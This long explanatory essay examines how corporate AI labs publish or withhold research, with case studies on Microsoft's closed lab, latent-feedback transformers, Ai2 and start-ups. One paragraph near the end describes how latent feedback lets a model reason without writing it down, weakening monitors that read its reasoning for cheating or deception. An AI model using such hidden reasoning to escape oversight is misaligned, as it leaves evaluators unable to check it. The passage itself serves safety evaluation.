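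Suppose a company has 100 results worth publishing in a year and withholds five. Its publication count falls by only 5%, but if one of the five would have been as influential as the Transformer, the public has lost more than it gained from the other 95. Citation counts don't capture the loss either, because the withheld results have no papers to cite.

When a company releases a much better model and says almost nothing about how it made it, outsiders know that some information is missing, but they can't tell how much of the improvement came from new ideas and how much from extra computing power.

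To measure secrecy directly, they would need to know the company's publication rate:

publication rate = results published ÷ results worth publishing

A company that published 150 papers might have had 160 results worth publishing, for a publication rate of 94%, or 400, for a rate of 37.5%. Outsiders could not tell which. People will disagree about which results were worth publishing, but a company could at least report how many papers its scientists submitted for approval and how many it blocked, without revealing any methods.

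### What the counts show about decline

The counts don't show that companies as a whole are doing less AI research, and companies' hiring of PhDs and dominance of notable models suggest they are doing more. But these totals can hide the closure of a single laboratory, because a new group at another company may make up for it. They are also too old to show the effects of Microsoft's 2026 reorganisation. In 2023, Microsoft Research Asia published more joint papers at AAAI and IJCAI than any other institution, so at least that part of Microsoft Research was still very active then.

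The counts are least useful for judging whether companies are directing research towards products, because they mostly leave out what the papers are about. Gnewuch and Ruas found that company funding was most common in language processing (11% of papers) and machine learning (10%). Both fields are close to companies' products, but they were also among the most exciting in science at the time, so companies might have chosen them for either reason.

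Better evidence that companies are publishing less of what they find comes from the drop in industry's most-cited papers and from how rarely companies release the training code for notable models. This suggests that companies still publish plenty of research, and the number of papers may still be growing, but they withhold more of the work that matters most to their competitors.

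## How do a laboratory's ideas reach the public, and what is lost when it closes?

Ideas leave a corporate research laboratory in papers, code and products. They also spread when scientists change jobs, interns return to their universities, and researchers help run conferences. If a company closes its laboratory, the published work remains available and the scientists take their knowledge elsewhere, but many joint projects end. If the company instead keeps the laboratory but stops publishing, the research can continue, though outsiders learn much less from it.

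### Papers and code

In 2006 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues at Microsoft's Silicon Valley laboratory established differential privacy, a mathematical way to limit what published statistics reveal about any one person. An older survey trick shows the principle. Each person secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the person tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is true, but the researcher can still estimate the total:

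share answering yes = 1/4 + true share ÷ 2

If 40% answer yes, the true share is about 30%. Differential privacy measures exactly how much protection this kind of randomness gives. Singer and Malkhi write that Microsoft did not use the technology, but that Apple and Google were adopting it a decade later. Both companies could already read the papers before Microsoft closed the laboratory in 2014, so their access to the research did not depend on the closure.

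When a laboratory closes, the public loses the papers its team has not yet written. Researchers who move to product teams can still publish, as Yahoo's did, but a good paper usually needs experiments that a product doesn't, such as tests of which part of a system produced the improvement. A product manager who knows that the system works has little reason to fund them. A company that forbids publication may run all of these experiments and keep the results private.

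Open-source code also survives a closure, but somebody has to fix its bugs and adapt it to new machines. Langford's program Vowpal Wabbit outlasted his time at Yahoo because Microsoft agreed to support it. Embedded researchers often write code that depends on the company's internal systems, so releasing it takes extra work. If a secretive company publishes the idea but not the code, outsiders can write their own version, as they did with Hadoop.

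### Where the Silicon Valley researchers went

At 7 a.m. on 18 September 2014, the Silicon Valley researchers received an email inviting them to a meeting with the vice-president of research. At 10 a.m. most of them got their notice. Dahlia Malkhi, who worked there, recalls Levin telling them at the farewell toast that companies "come and go" but their connections with one another would last.

By early 2015, according to Malkhi and Singer, the team had scattered to universities and to leading technical jobs at Silicon Valley companies. Some, including Malkhi, went to the software company VMware, whose laboratory borrowed heavily from Levin's way of running research. Malkhi regards VMware's laboratory as the fourth in a line, after Xerox PARC, Taylor's laboratory at Digital Equipment Corporation and Levin's at Microsoft.

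Some of the laboratory's technical knowledge spread through its researchers' later work. In 2013 six of them published a paper on Naiad, a system that lets many computers process data continuously as it arrives. Four later joined Google and co-wrote its 2016 paper on TensorFlow. A fifth, Frank McSherry, developed Naiad's ideas further as open-source software and in 2019 co-founded Materialize, a database company that builds on that software.

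This partly supports the claim that closing a laboratory spreads knowledge. Malkhi and Singer name no one who left research or published less afterwards, and they don't count where people went. Good computer scientists in Silicon Valley also change jobs often, so some would have gone to Google or started companies anyway. A fair test would compare these scientists with similar ones whose laboratory stayed open. The closure probably sped up the spread of practical know-how, which people learn by building systems and rarely write down. It did much less to spread ideas like differential privacy, which the laboratory had published years before.

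California's courts generally don't enforce contracts that bar people from joining a competitor, so the Silicon Valley researchers were free to join one. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind held some of its British staff to such contracts for up to a year. Companies that keep their methods secret have the most reason to use these contracts, because their departing scientists know things that competitors can't learn from published papers. Embedded researchers can change jobs as easily as anyone else, but more of their knowledge is about their old employer's systems and is less useful elsewhere.

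### What a scattered team cannot rebuild

Singer and Malkhi write that the "critical mass" the team had formed at Microsoft was "lost forever". In Levin's laboratory a project went ahead only if enough colleagues joined it. A new storage system might need one person who understands disks, another who understands networks and a third who can prove that the system never loses data. If the three go to different companies, each has to find new partners and learn a new employer's code. They also may not be free to work with one another, particularly if their employers compete.

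Economists have measured what inventors lose when such a partnership ends. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), Jaravel, Petkova and Bell used American tax and patent records to follow inventors whose co-inventor had died young. Eight years later, the survivors had 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations, and earned 4% less than comparable inventors. Each separation caused by a laboratory's closure should do less harm than a death, because former colleagues can still talk to one another, but a closure separates dozens of people at once.

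Scientists can also lose their source of good problems. Leslie Lamport, a Turing Award winner who worked at the laboratory, said that he liked industrial research "because of the input". He said he would have thought of only a few problems on his own, whereas people building real systems kept meeting new ones. His best-known work began with practical problems, including how computers can agree when some of them send false messages. A researcher who moves to a university may lose daily contact with large systems.

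Researchers lose less when they move as a group. Yahoo's New York researchers kept working together at Microsoft in 2012, and the four Naiad authors who went to Google could at least work with one another. They still had to leave their old employer's code and data behind. AI Frontiers' system for training small models, for example, was available only inside Microsoft Research, so people who left Microsoft had to start again.

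### Interns and conference work

When a laboratory closes, students lose a place to work and their universities lose a source of news about industry. A move within one company can have the same effect. Langford wrote that after the move to Microsoft AI, the people at AI Frontiers would offer no internships in the coming year. A company that embeds its researchers in product teams can still take interns, but those teams are more likely to assign a feature to finish by September than a risky experiment. If the company forbids publication, a student may learn a lot over the summer but leave without a paper.

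Conference work is easier to take to a new employer. Langford was one of the two programme chairs of ICML in 2012 and moved from Yahoo to Microsoft a few weeks before the conference. But the new employer has to allow time for the work, and there is a lot of it. The five AI conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied published about 12,000 papers in 2024. At three reviews each, the accepted papers alone needed about 36,000 reviews. A scientist in a product team has to fit this work around product deadlines.

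A scientist from a secretive company can still referee papers, but less usefully. Suppose a university group submits a training method that works on small models, and the referee knows from confidential tests that it fails on large ones. The referee can't give the reason for rejecting the paper without revealing the tests. The referee also reads other people's unpublished work and contributes little in return.

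### Products that others can study

The Silicon Valley laboratory also helped develop local reconstruction codes, which make cloud storage cheaper. Microsoft's published design splits data into 12 pieces and calculates four spare pieces that the system can use to rebuild lost ones. With an ordinary code of the same size, the system must read 12 pieces to rebuild one, but with Microsoft's it usually reads six, because two of the spare pieces each protect only half of the data. Customers benefit from the lower cost, but they can't learn the method by storing their files. According to Singer and Malkhi, other companies now use these codes too, and they could learn the method from the 2012 paper.

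Products outlast a laboratory if the company keeps selling them, and researchers embedded in product teams can bring ideas into products sooner. If a company stops publishing, the public may see its research only through its products.

Competitors can learn something from an AI product by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, but this copies abilities without explaining them. In December 2026 Zhu Wenjia, a manager in ByteDance's AI group Seed, explained why the group had decided against it. In *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线*, 邓 and 张 (2026) report Zhu's view that adding a few trillion tokens of distilled data quickly improves a model, but teaches a team no method if it doesn't know how the data was produced. The extra data also makes it hard to tell how good the team's own earlier training was. Zhu had an interest in making ByteDance's choice look principled, but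 the technical point is sound.

### How the Full-Bandwidth Transformer works

The Full-Bandwidth Transformer, the AI Frontiers design that Langford cited, reached the public by several of these routes within a few months. The researchers released the paper and code in August 2026. The two lead authors were interns from Johns Hopkins and Princeton. The Princeton student was also first author of a paper on a related design, which had appeared in July.

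A language model writes one token at a time. It computes each token through a stack of layers, and the top layer produces a list of numbers from which the model chooses the token. In an ordinary transformer, only the chosen token goes back to the bottom of the stack. A model in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) chooses from 100,352 tokens, so each choice can carry at most log₂(100,352), or about 17 bits, whereas the top layer's list has 1,536 numbers. If the model has worked out something useful that the token doesn't express, its lower layers can't use the result directly. The model has to write it out in words or work it out again.

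The new design sends the whole list back together with the token, which the researchers call latent feedback:

next input = (A × top layer's numbers) ⊙ σ(B × chosen token's numbers)

A and B are tables of numbers that the model learns. The function σ turns each of the token's numbers into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item. If one item from the top layer is 4 and the token's value for it is 0.25, 1 goes into the next step. This adds less than 1% to the computation for each token.

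Training is harder. An ordinary transformer can train on all the tokens of a text at once, because the text is already known. With feedback, each token needs the result from the one before, and doing them in order would be far too slow. Wang and colleagues instead ran the whole text through the model more than once, each time giving every position the top-layer result that the previous run had produced for its neighbour. Three runs came close to the exact answer. To save money, they used one run for 75% of the training, two for 22% and three for the last 3%, so the average was

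0.75 × 1 + 0.22 × 2 + 0.03 × 3 = 1.28 runs

The final 3% was essential. Without it, the model became unstable when the feedback continued for longer than it had in training.

The researchers tested models with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The table shows the percentage of problems the models solved after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. Each model had three attempts on the coding tests.

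| Test | Ordinary, 400 billion tokens | Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens | Feedback, 400 billion tokens | Feedback, prompt read twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 68.4 | 70.1 | 71.0 | 71.8 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 46.4 | 47.4 | 45.4 | 48.4 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 44.9 | 50.0 | 47.2 | 47.6 |
| MBPP (coding) | 40.3 | 41.9 | 40.6 | 41.7 |

When it processed the prompt twice, the feedback model beat the ordinary model trained on the same text in all four tests. It also beat the trillion-token model on both mathematics tests, with about half as much computing power used in training. The gains are useful but uneven, and the paper's summary is suitably modest in saying that the new models match or approach ordinary ones trained on about 1.5 times as much text.

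### Did ByteDance build on Microsoft's work?

Langford thought ByteDance's experiments suggested that a variant of this design might match a model twice its size. ByteDance Seed released the experiments in *Recycler* (2026) on 25 October, eleven weeks after Microsoft's paper. Recycler also feeds the previous token's internal numbers into the next step. ByteDance reports that it outperforms models with two to three times as many parameters and is especially efficient in reasoning and mathematics.

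Neither the resemblance nor Langford's description of the design as a variant shows that ByteDance got the idea from Microsoft. *Recycler*'s abstract traces it to a different observation, about small add-ons that help a model predict several tokens ahead. One of these, with only about 2% of the main model's parameters, predicted as well as a separate model about a quarter of the main model's size. This add-on received internal numbers as well as tokens, so ByteDance's researchers tried giving both to the main model. They also tested the design at every stage of training, and that testing probably took longer than eleven weeks.

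Microsoft's team had learned from ByteDance. Wang and colleagues give two possible reasons why three runs are enough, one of which is that they corrected the model's predictions after every run. They cite several papers to support this practice, including *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by ByteDance researchers and academics. The Microsoft team traces its main idea to its own earlier project, in which a model learned to predict its next internal state.

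Other groups were close to the same design. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), a different team of researchers from Microsoft and two universities, had released a related design in May. If Microsoft had kept the August paper secret, the public would probably have had something very similar by October. Secrecy does less damage when several groups are near the same result and at least one of them publishes.

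### What outsiders did with the paper

Publication also let other people question the design. In the discussion of *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) on the website Hugging Face, a reader asked whether an ordinary model might do better with the same computing power. One of the researchers replied that they had too few results to say, because they lacked the computing power to get more.

In November, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), a group outside Microsoft, gave a fuller answer in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*. They trained models of up to 778 million parameters with and without a version of feedback closer to ByteDance's. When the models were the same size and had plenty of text, feedback reduced the computing power needed to reach a given accuracy by up to 48%. When text was very scarce, feedback increased the computing power needed by 8%. Overall, feedback improved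 a model about as much as making it 14% larger.

This is much less than Langford's factor of two. The group calculated that a company free to choose the model's size would predict text slightly better by spending the same training budget on an ordinary model about 1.2 times larger, though that model would cost more to run. ByteDance stressed reasoning and mathematics, where feedback may help more than it does in predicting ordinary text, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But the outside test casts doubt on whether the design would halve training costs in general.

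Wang and colleagues had also left a practical problem unsolved. Companies often speed up a model by having it predict several tokens ahead and then check the predictions together, but in a model with feedback, each check needs the result of the previous one. Huang, Ma and Liu (2026), in *Feedback Shortcut*, trained a small add-on to estimate the missing results, which made their models run 2.4 to 2.8 times faster with about 2% more training and almost no loss of quality.

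On 3 December Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), from the University of Hong Kong and Yale, improved the design itself in *Attention Latent Feedback*. They found that feedback works better from a layer slightly below the top than from the top layer. They let each layer draw on several layers from the previous token, and their version beat the Full-Bandwidth Transformer at all three sizes they tried. They also released their code.

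Within four months of the first paper, outsiders had measured the design's value, removed an obstacle and found a better version. Meanwhile, Langford could not get his methods seriously considered inside Microsoft AI. Microsoft paid for the original research, but its competitors may benefit more unless Microsoft uses the design.

### When Bell Labs' patents became free

A 1956 antitrust settlement let economists measure what happens when a company has to open its inventions to everyone. The United States had sued AT&T in 1949, accusing it of shutting other manufacturers out of the market for telephone equipment. AT&T kept its monopoly but had to license its 7,820 existing patents, most of them from Bell Labs, without charge. They made up about 1.3% of all American patents then in force.

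Martin Watzinger and colleagues studied the settlement's effect in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020). They compared AT&T's patents with others from the same year and field that inventors had cited equally often before the lawsuit. After the settlement, other companies' citations of the AT&T patents rose by about 17% relative to the comparison patents, mainly because young and small companies built on AT&T's work.

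The increase came entirely from outside telecommunications. AT&T still bought nearly all its equipment from its own manufacturer, so another company that used a free patent to design a better telephone switch had almost nobody to sell it to. A company making something else, such as computers, could use the free transistor patents and find customers.

The study shows that research has more effect when others are free to use it, but we can't infer from it how much they would gain from an AI company's secret methods. Engineers could already read AT&T's patents before the 1956 settlement, which only removed the cost and legal risk of using them. Opening a secret method would also show people how it works, which could make the effect larger. But the effect would be smaller if competitors would soon have found the method themselves, because secrecy, unlike a patent, wouldn't have stopped them from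 using it.

Even a patent leaves out much of what a company needs to know to use an invention. When Bell Labs licensed the transistor in 1952, it invited the 40 companies that had paid for licences to a nine-day course that included a factory visit. Access to an idea may also be of little use without other resources. A free patent on switches was of little use to a telecommunications company with no customers, and a free method for training very large models is similarly of little direct use to a university that can't afford the computers.

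### What secrecy costs people who check results

Outsiders who try to repeat a company's result need the method, the data and the settings. If one is missing, they can't tell whether a failure means the claim is wrong or they left something out. The DAPO team faced this problem even though it had DeepSeek's paper to work from. Its first attempt to reproduce the method scored far below the published result.

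In October 2025, ByteDance's Seed group released Ouro, a looped model, which passes each token through the same layers several times. Nearly a year later, according to 邓 and 张, press reports said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used a similar design. If the reports are right, OpenAI probably knows how well looping works in a very large model, but other scientists have only these reports to go on.

Companies can also withdraw the product that scientists were studying. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut off general access to Codex, its model for writing code. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that about a hundred papers relied on it. After complaints, OpenAI kept it available to researchers. A company can't withdraw a model this way once it has released the weights for anyone to download.

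Missing details can make a safety claim almost meaningless. Suppose a company says that its model never gave dangerous instructions in testing, but doesn't say how many tests it ran. After n independent tests without a failure, a standard rule gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible:

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n

The model might still fail up to 1% of the time after 300 tests, but no more than 0.01% after 30,000. If people made a million similar requests a day, the first rate would allow up to 10,000 dangerous answers and the second up to 100. The company could publish the number of tests without helping a competitor. Outsiders would also need to know how it chose the questions, since easy ones prove little, and whether it had trained the model on them.

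Some safety checks depend on the model's design. Companies and outside evaluators read the reasoning a model writes before its answer, looking for signs that it is cheating or trying to deceive them. Wang and colleagues warn that latent feedback makes this harder, because the model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. They suggest tools that examine the model's internal numbers directly. Outsiders can build and test such tools if the design is published. If a company adopted latent feedback secretly, evaluators might keep trusting the written reasoning too much.

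Evaluators with confidential access, as METR had at Anthropic, can check some of a company's claims, but other scientists can't repeat the work.

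## Can universities, nonprofits and start-ups take the laboratories' place?

Universities, nonprofits and start-ups can each do part of the laboratories' work. At its best, a large corporate laboratory combined steady funding, ample computing power, contact with real problems and freedom to publish. Universities and nonprofits can publish freely, but they can't afford to train the largest AI models. Some start-ups have far more money, but they depend on investors who expect a return, and they often don't publish their best work.

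### Intel's campus laboratories and the centres that followed

For about ten years the chip maker Intel ran three small laboratories, which it called "lablets", beside universities in Berkeley, Seattle and Pittsburgh. Intel's staff worked there with professors and students on research less closely tied to its products than the work of its main laboratories. The Berkeley laboratory helped start PlanetLab, a worldwide network of computers on which academics tested new internet services. In early 2011 Intel decided to close all three laboratories and spend $100 million over five years on research centres inside universities.

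Intel said it had spent much of its money on running and staffing the old laboratories, and predicted that American academics would get up to five times as much under the new arrangement. The first centre, on visual computing, linked Stanford with seven other universities. A centre typically had four Intel researchers, according to the University of Washington's *Intel Spreads Its University Research Bets* (2011). Intel later announced that the seventh centre, on social computing, had received the last $15 million of the $100 million. If eight universities shared $15 million equally over five years, each would get $375,000 a year, which is enough for a professor's research group but not for a laboratory.

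Researchers at the centre for big data, at MIT, built BigDAWG, a system that lets one question draw on several kinds of database, and tried it on the records of intensive-care patients. Stavros Papadopoulos, an Intel researcher working there, began TileDB, a program for storing very large tables of data such as satellite images. The team published a paper and released the code, geneticists adopted a tool built on it, and in 2017 Papadopoulos founded a company to develop TileDB. Ideas from PARC and Microsoft spread in much the same way. This example shows that Intel's withdrawal from the campuses did not end its open research, but one success is not enough to judge whether the centres achieved more than the old laboratories would have.

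The centres were less secure, however, because Intel could "tune its research agenda" across them and had promised money for only five years. An American doctorate in computing often takes longer than that, so a student who joined in a centre's second year couldn't count on Intel to fund the whole degree.

Randy Katz, a computer scientist at Berkeley, did not think this made universities unusual. In comments quoted by MIT Technology Review in April 2011, he wrote that no company leaves a laboratory unconstrained for ever, and that ten years was "a pretty good run". He expected Microsoft Research to lose its freedom at the next change of management. Microsoft closed its Silicon Valley laboratory seven months after Nadella took over, but its other laboratories kept much of their freedom for years.

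### AI professors who leave for industry

A university can replace a laboratory only if it keeps enough good scientists. Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, counted 211 AI professors who left their universities fully or partly between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded start-ups. Companies offered much higher pay, more data and more computing power.

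To find out how professors' departures affected students, the economists studied 504 people who graduated from 84 North American universities between 2010 and 2018 and later founded AI start-ups. They compared the number of founders from each university, and the money those founders raised, with how many professors had left and when. A one-standard-deviation increase in departures of tenured professors, four to six years before a class graduated, was associated with nearly 5% fewer founders and with start-ups that raised 20%, or about $1.66 million, less in early funding. Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect.

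The timing suggests that the students had missed out on the professors' knowledge. Students who arrived after a deep-learning expert had left never took that professor's course, while those already in their third year probably had. Gofman and Jin also tested other explanations. The departures did not reduce the number of start-ups in other kinds of information technology, so the universities were not simply becoming worse at producing founders. The universities also did not attract fewer doctoral students with prestigious AI fellowships.

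A department could still have been declining in AI specifically, which would both drive away professors and leave students less prepared. Start-ups are also only a rough measure of how well a university trains researchers. But the finding matters for companies too, because university doctorates appear to encourage corporate research more than university papers do.

When these professors joined laboratories that published, the public lost their teaching but could still read their work. If they now join companies that keep their methods secret, the public loses access to their research as well. A part-time post may be a good compromise, since the professor can keep teaching. Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain*, an article on an early draft of the study, asked whether such posts do as much harm as complete departures but did not answer the question.

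### Should universities accept more company money?

In an address on 2 June 2026, Marcia McNutt, the outgoing president of the U.S. National Academy of Sciences, urged scientists to form partnerships with industry and urged universities to support those who did, according to Scientific American's *U.S. science must innovate or die, National Academy of Sciences president says*. Her example was the computer science department at the University of Washington, where a large share of the professors work half-time in industry.

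The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow replied the next day in *The Industrialization of Academic Research*, writing that "Academics should not have two masters" (Fortnow, 2026). People become academics to choose their own research and to teach the next generation, and Fortnow thought both were harder for someone who spent half the week at a company. He understood why universities and companies wanted these posts, but worried that academics were bending their research to suit companies and wealthy donors' foundations.

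McNutt's case depends partly on the problems with federal funding. Quartz reported that the federal government's share of American spending on basic research fell from 52% in 2012 to 41% in 2023, while the share from business rose from 21% to 35%. Federal grants also take a lot of work. McNutt showed a graph in which the number of rules that researchers must follow rose from none in 1990 to well over 300, and academics now spend close to half their time on compliance.

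Government money may also come with less freedom. The White House budget office had just proposed to give political appointees the final say on grants. COSSA's *NASEM Hosts Third Annual State of the Science Address* says McNutt was concerned that the proposed rule would also take away scientists' control over whether and where they publish. A professor with a federal grant could then have less freedom to publish than a scientist at IBM. McNutt wanted scientists to resist this interference and to improve what they could in the meantime.

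Fortnow gave no evidence of how far company money has changed what academics study, which is hard to measure because nobody records the projects that professors decided not to propose. But Intel's right to adjust the agenda of its centres shows how money could have that effect. A professor who wanted to keep the grant would have had good reason to drop a topic that no longer interested Intel.

Both arguments apply better to some fields than to others. An academic studying how people misuse a chatbot, or why a very large training run fails, may learn more in a month at a company than in a year outside. A theorist like Fortnow needs little equipment and gains much less from a company, so has less reason to give up half the week.

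### Public computing

Governments can reduce this dependence by giving academics computing power. The main American programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), began as a pilot in January 2024 and is led by the National Science Foundation (NSF). It connects researchers with computers, data and AI models provided by public bodies and companies. NSF says the pilot has supported over 800 research projects. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that it reached about 900 research teams and educators, in every state, in its first two and a half years.

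The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is making the programme permanent, GovExec (2026) reported. In September NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run it. The centre can spend the money on coordination and support but not on research or computers, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

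The computers therefore have to come from elsewhere, including more than 25 partners outside government, among them Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft Research offers selected projects the use of Nvidia's A100 chips, which first went on sale in 2020. Academics who use the programme to depend less on companies may still be using a company's machines.

Britain has bought more of its own equipment. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips for researchers to share. A year earlier, Elon Musk's company xAI had started its Colossus data centre with 100,000 of them.

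Public computing is still enough for much useful science. Academics can run many small-scale tests like the one outsiders ran on Microsoft's latent feedback, but they can't test whether a method still works in the largest models, which is often what a company most wants to know.

### The Allen Institute for AI

The Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, resembles a corporate laboratory more than most universities do. Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen started this Seattle nonprofit in 2014, and in March 2026 it had roughly 200 staff. Its researchers build language models called Olmo and release nearly everything, including the weights, training data, code and testing tools.

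Ai2's *Olmo 3*, which announced its main models of November 2025, calls this the "model flow". It includes checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Checkpoints let scientists run experiments that they couldn't run with only the final weights. For example, if they suspect that a batch of textbooks taught the model arithmetic, they can take the checkpoint from just before the textbooks, continue training with and without them, and compare the results.

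Yuan He, then at Oxford, used Olmo to study why models recognise a fact when it is stated one way but not another. He and his colleagues traced the difference to how often the names involved appeared in the training text, so they needed access to that text.

Sharing the intermediate steps can also save other groups a lot of money. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that in some cases 82% of a training effort goes into exploratory work. At that rate, a model that costs $10 million to develop would include $8.2 million of experiments. If the company releases only the weights, other groups have to repeat any of those experiments they need.

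The institute's funding has become less steady. Allen's company and then his estate used to support it, but its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up on Allen's instructions. People who knew the situation told GeekWire that the fund was replacing a general annual budget with grants for particular proposals, and that it would probably favour practical uses of AI over building models. The fund replied that the institute's mission was unchanged and that it was still developing its own strategy. General Electric's researchers faced a similar change in 1986, when they had to start finding a sponsor for each project.

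The institute has found other supporters. NSF and Nvidia are providing $152 million over five years for open models for science, including $77 million from Nvidia. That averages about $30 million a year, while the largest companies spend billions. In November 2026 Google agreed to give about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud computing, to turn a Google weather model into an open tool for projecting climate change (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). The project continues a company's research in the open, but it is also the kind of applied work the fund is said to prefer.

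### The departures to Microsoft

Ali Farhadi, who had led the institute since 2023, left in March 2026. The institute's chairman, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models, and that this was "really hard" for a nonprofit. The board had to ask whether trying to keep up with the technology giants was the best use of charitable money.

Farhadi went to Microsoft AI with the chief operating officer and two research leaders, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna. GeekWire reported that at least ten people from the institute had made the same move by May, including the core of the Olmo team. The *Olmo 3* paper by Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) lists six of them as lead contributors. Ten people are about 5% of the staff, but few others knew as much about training these models. Langford later accused Microsoft AI of preferring scaling to research.

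Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna kept their professorships at the University of Washington, in the department McNutt had praised, so students there may still learn from them. But Microsoft now decides how much of their work on its models other people can read.

Nathan Lambert, who led much of the later training of Olmo, left soon afterwards to work independently on open models. In *Farewell Ai2*, Lambert (2026) admits that the institute's models were "far from the frontier in performance", but argues that they were influential because other researchers could build on them. Many graduate students at one leading university told him they were doing this. But he thought that fully open methods for the later stages of training were further behind than ever.

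The institute kept publishing. Iz Beltagy, a former member of the Olmo team, returned to lead it, and the computers that NSF and Nvidia paid for came into use in May. In October *Nature* published the institute's method for converting language models to read raw bytes instead of word fragments, according to Ai2 (2026). On 30 November Ai2 released Olmicro, five small models with their checkpoints, code and training logs. The next day it released an AI research agent and its data (Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*).

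These models have between 275 million and 4 billion parameters, whereas the largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion. Small models are often better for controlled experiments, because a scientist can train many of them. In October the institute also released software for training much larger models, so it has not abandoned large models. It is too early to tell whether the new team can produce another model as useful as Olmo 3.

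Universities would be worse off if Ai2 couldn't keep releasing its open Olmo models. Ai2 points out that universities and smaller laboratories often rely on open models because they can't make their own. Chinese companies' open-weight models could replace Olmo for some purposes, but usually not for studies that need the training data.

### Start-ups and privately funded institutes

Investors and wealthy donors have recently put large sums into organisations that they compare with Bell Labs. Periodic Labs, for example, raised more than $300 million to build AI systems that run physical experiments, and hired over 20 researchers from OpenAI, Meta and Google, according to Quartz. The research such organisations publish is a better test of whether they can replace corporate laboratories than their funding or hiring, and three of them had released substantial work by the end of 2025.

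Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded the start-up Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 and promised to publish papers, technical posts and code frequently. The company raised $2 billion that summer. In September its researchers explained why a language model can give different answers to the same question even with all deliberate randomness turned off.

The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result back to 100, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A busy server processes many people's questions together, and the number of questions can change the order in which it adds. The resulting difference may be enough to change a word, and then everything after it.

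The researchers asked one of Alibaba's open-weight models the same question 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. After they fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly. They released the code, so anyone who needs to repeat an experiment exactly can use it. The work began with a practical problem and also helps competitors, as the work of a good corporate laboratory does.

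It also suited the company's business. Its first product, launched the next month, helps customers adapt open-weight models, so the company gains when those models work better. Even with $2 billion, the company has not been stable, and two of its co-founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026, less than a year after it opened.

Profluent, a Californian start-up, uses AI to design proteins. Jeff Bezos led its $106 million funding round in 2025. Like the larger AI companies, it publishes real science but keeps its most capable model private. Its scientists used a language model to design a protein that edits human genes, described it in *Nature* and let others use it for free. But when they reported on a family of protein models with up to 46 billion parameters, they released the weights only of versions with up to 3 billion.

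Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, helped start the nonprofit Arc Institute in 2021 with about $650 million from several donors. The institute works with Stanford and two campuses of the University of California, and funds its leading scientists for eight years at a time to study what they like. In 2025 its researchers and their partners released the weights, code and data for Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter model trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Nvidia helped them train it on more than 2,000 Nvidia chips.

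Arc offers steadier funding than most companies and as much freedom to publish as a university. But it is a biology institute, and Nvidia could help make Evo 2 public without giving up anything it sells. A company that trains chatbots would have more to lose by helping a nonprofit build an equally good chatbot.

### What each can replace

| Organisation | Steady money | Computing power | Real problems | Freedom to publish |
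|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | Secure jobs for tenured professors, but short grants | Low | Mostly through partners | High, if funders allow it |
| Ai2 | Moderate, increasingly for set projects | Moderate | Yes, in science and conservation | High |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Depends on investors | High | Yes, from customers | The company decides |
| Profluent | Depends on investors | Moderate | Yes, in medicine | The company decides |
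| Arc Institute | High | Moderate, with Nvidia's help | Yes, in biology | High |

Universities can replace most of the laboratories' work in theoretical computer science, and they train the people everyone else hires. The nonprofit Ai2 gives other scientists more to build on than most companies do. Start-ups can turn an idea into a product faster than Xerox did.

Universities, nonprofits and start-ups can't easily do open research on the methods behind the largest AI models. Suppose a scientist wants to know whether latent feedback still helps in a model a thousand times larger than the one Microsoft tested. A university would let the scientist publish the answer but couldn't pay for the experiment. Ai2, a nonprofit, could test a model perhaps thirty times larger than Microsoft's. A well-funded start-up might manage more, but its investors would want it to use a successful method before competitors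 heard about it, and it would have little reason to write a paper about a failed one.

Partnerships can provide some of the missing support, as NSF and Nvidia do for Ai2. But each partner has its own reasons for taking part and can leave when the agreement ends. The agreement with NSF and Nvidia lasts five years, whereas AT&T's telephone subscribers supported Bell Labs for nearly sixty.
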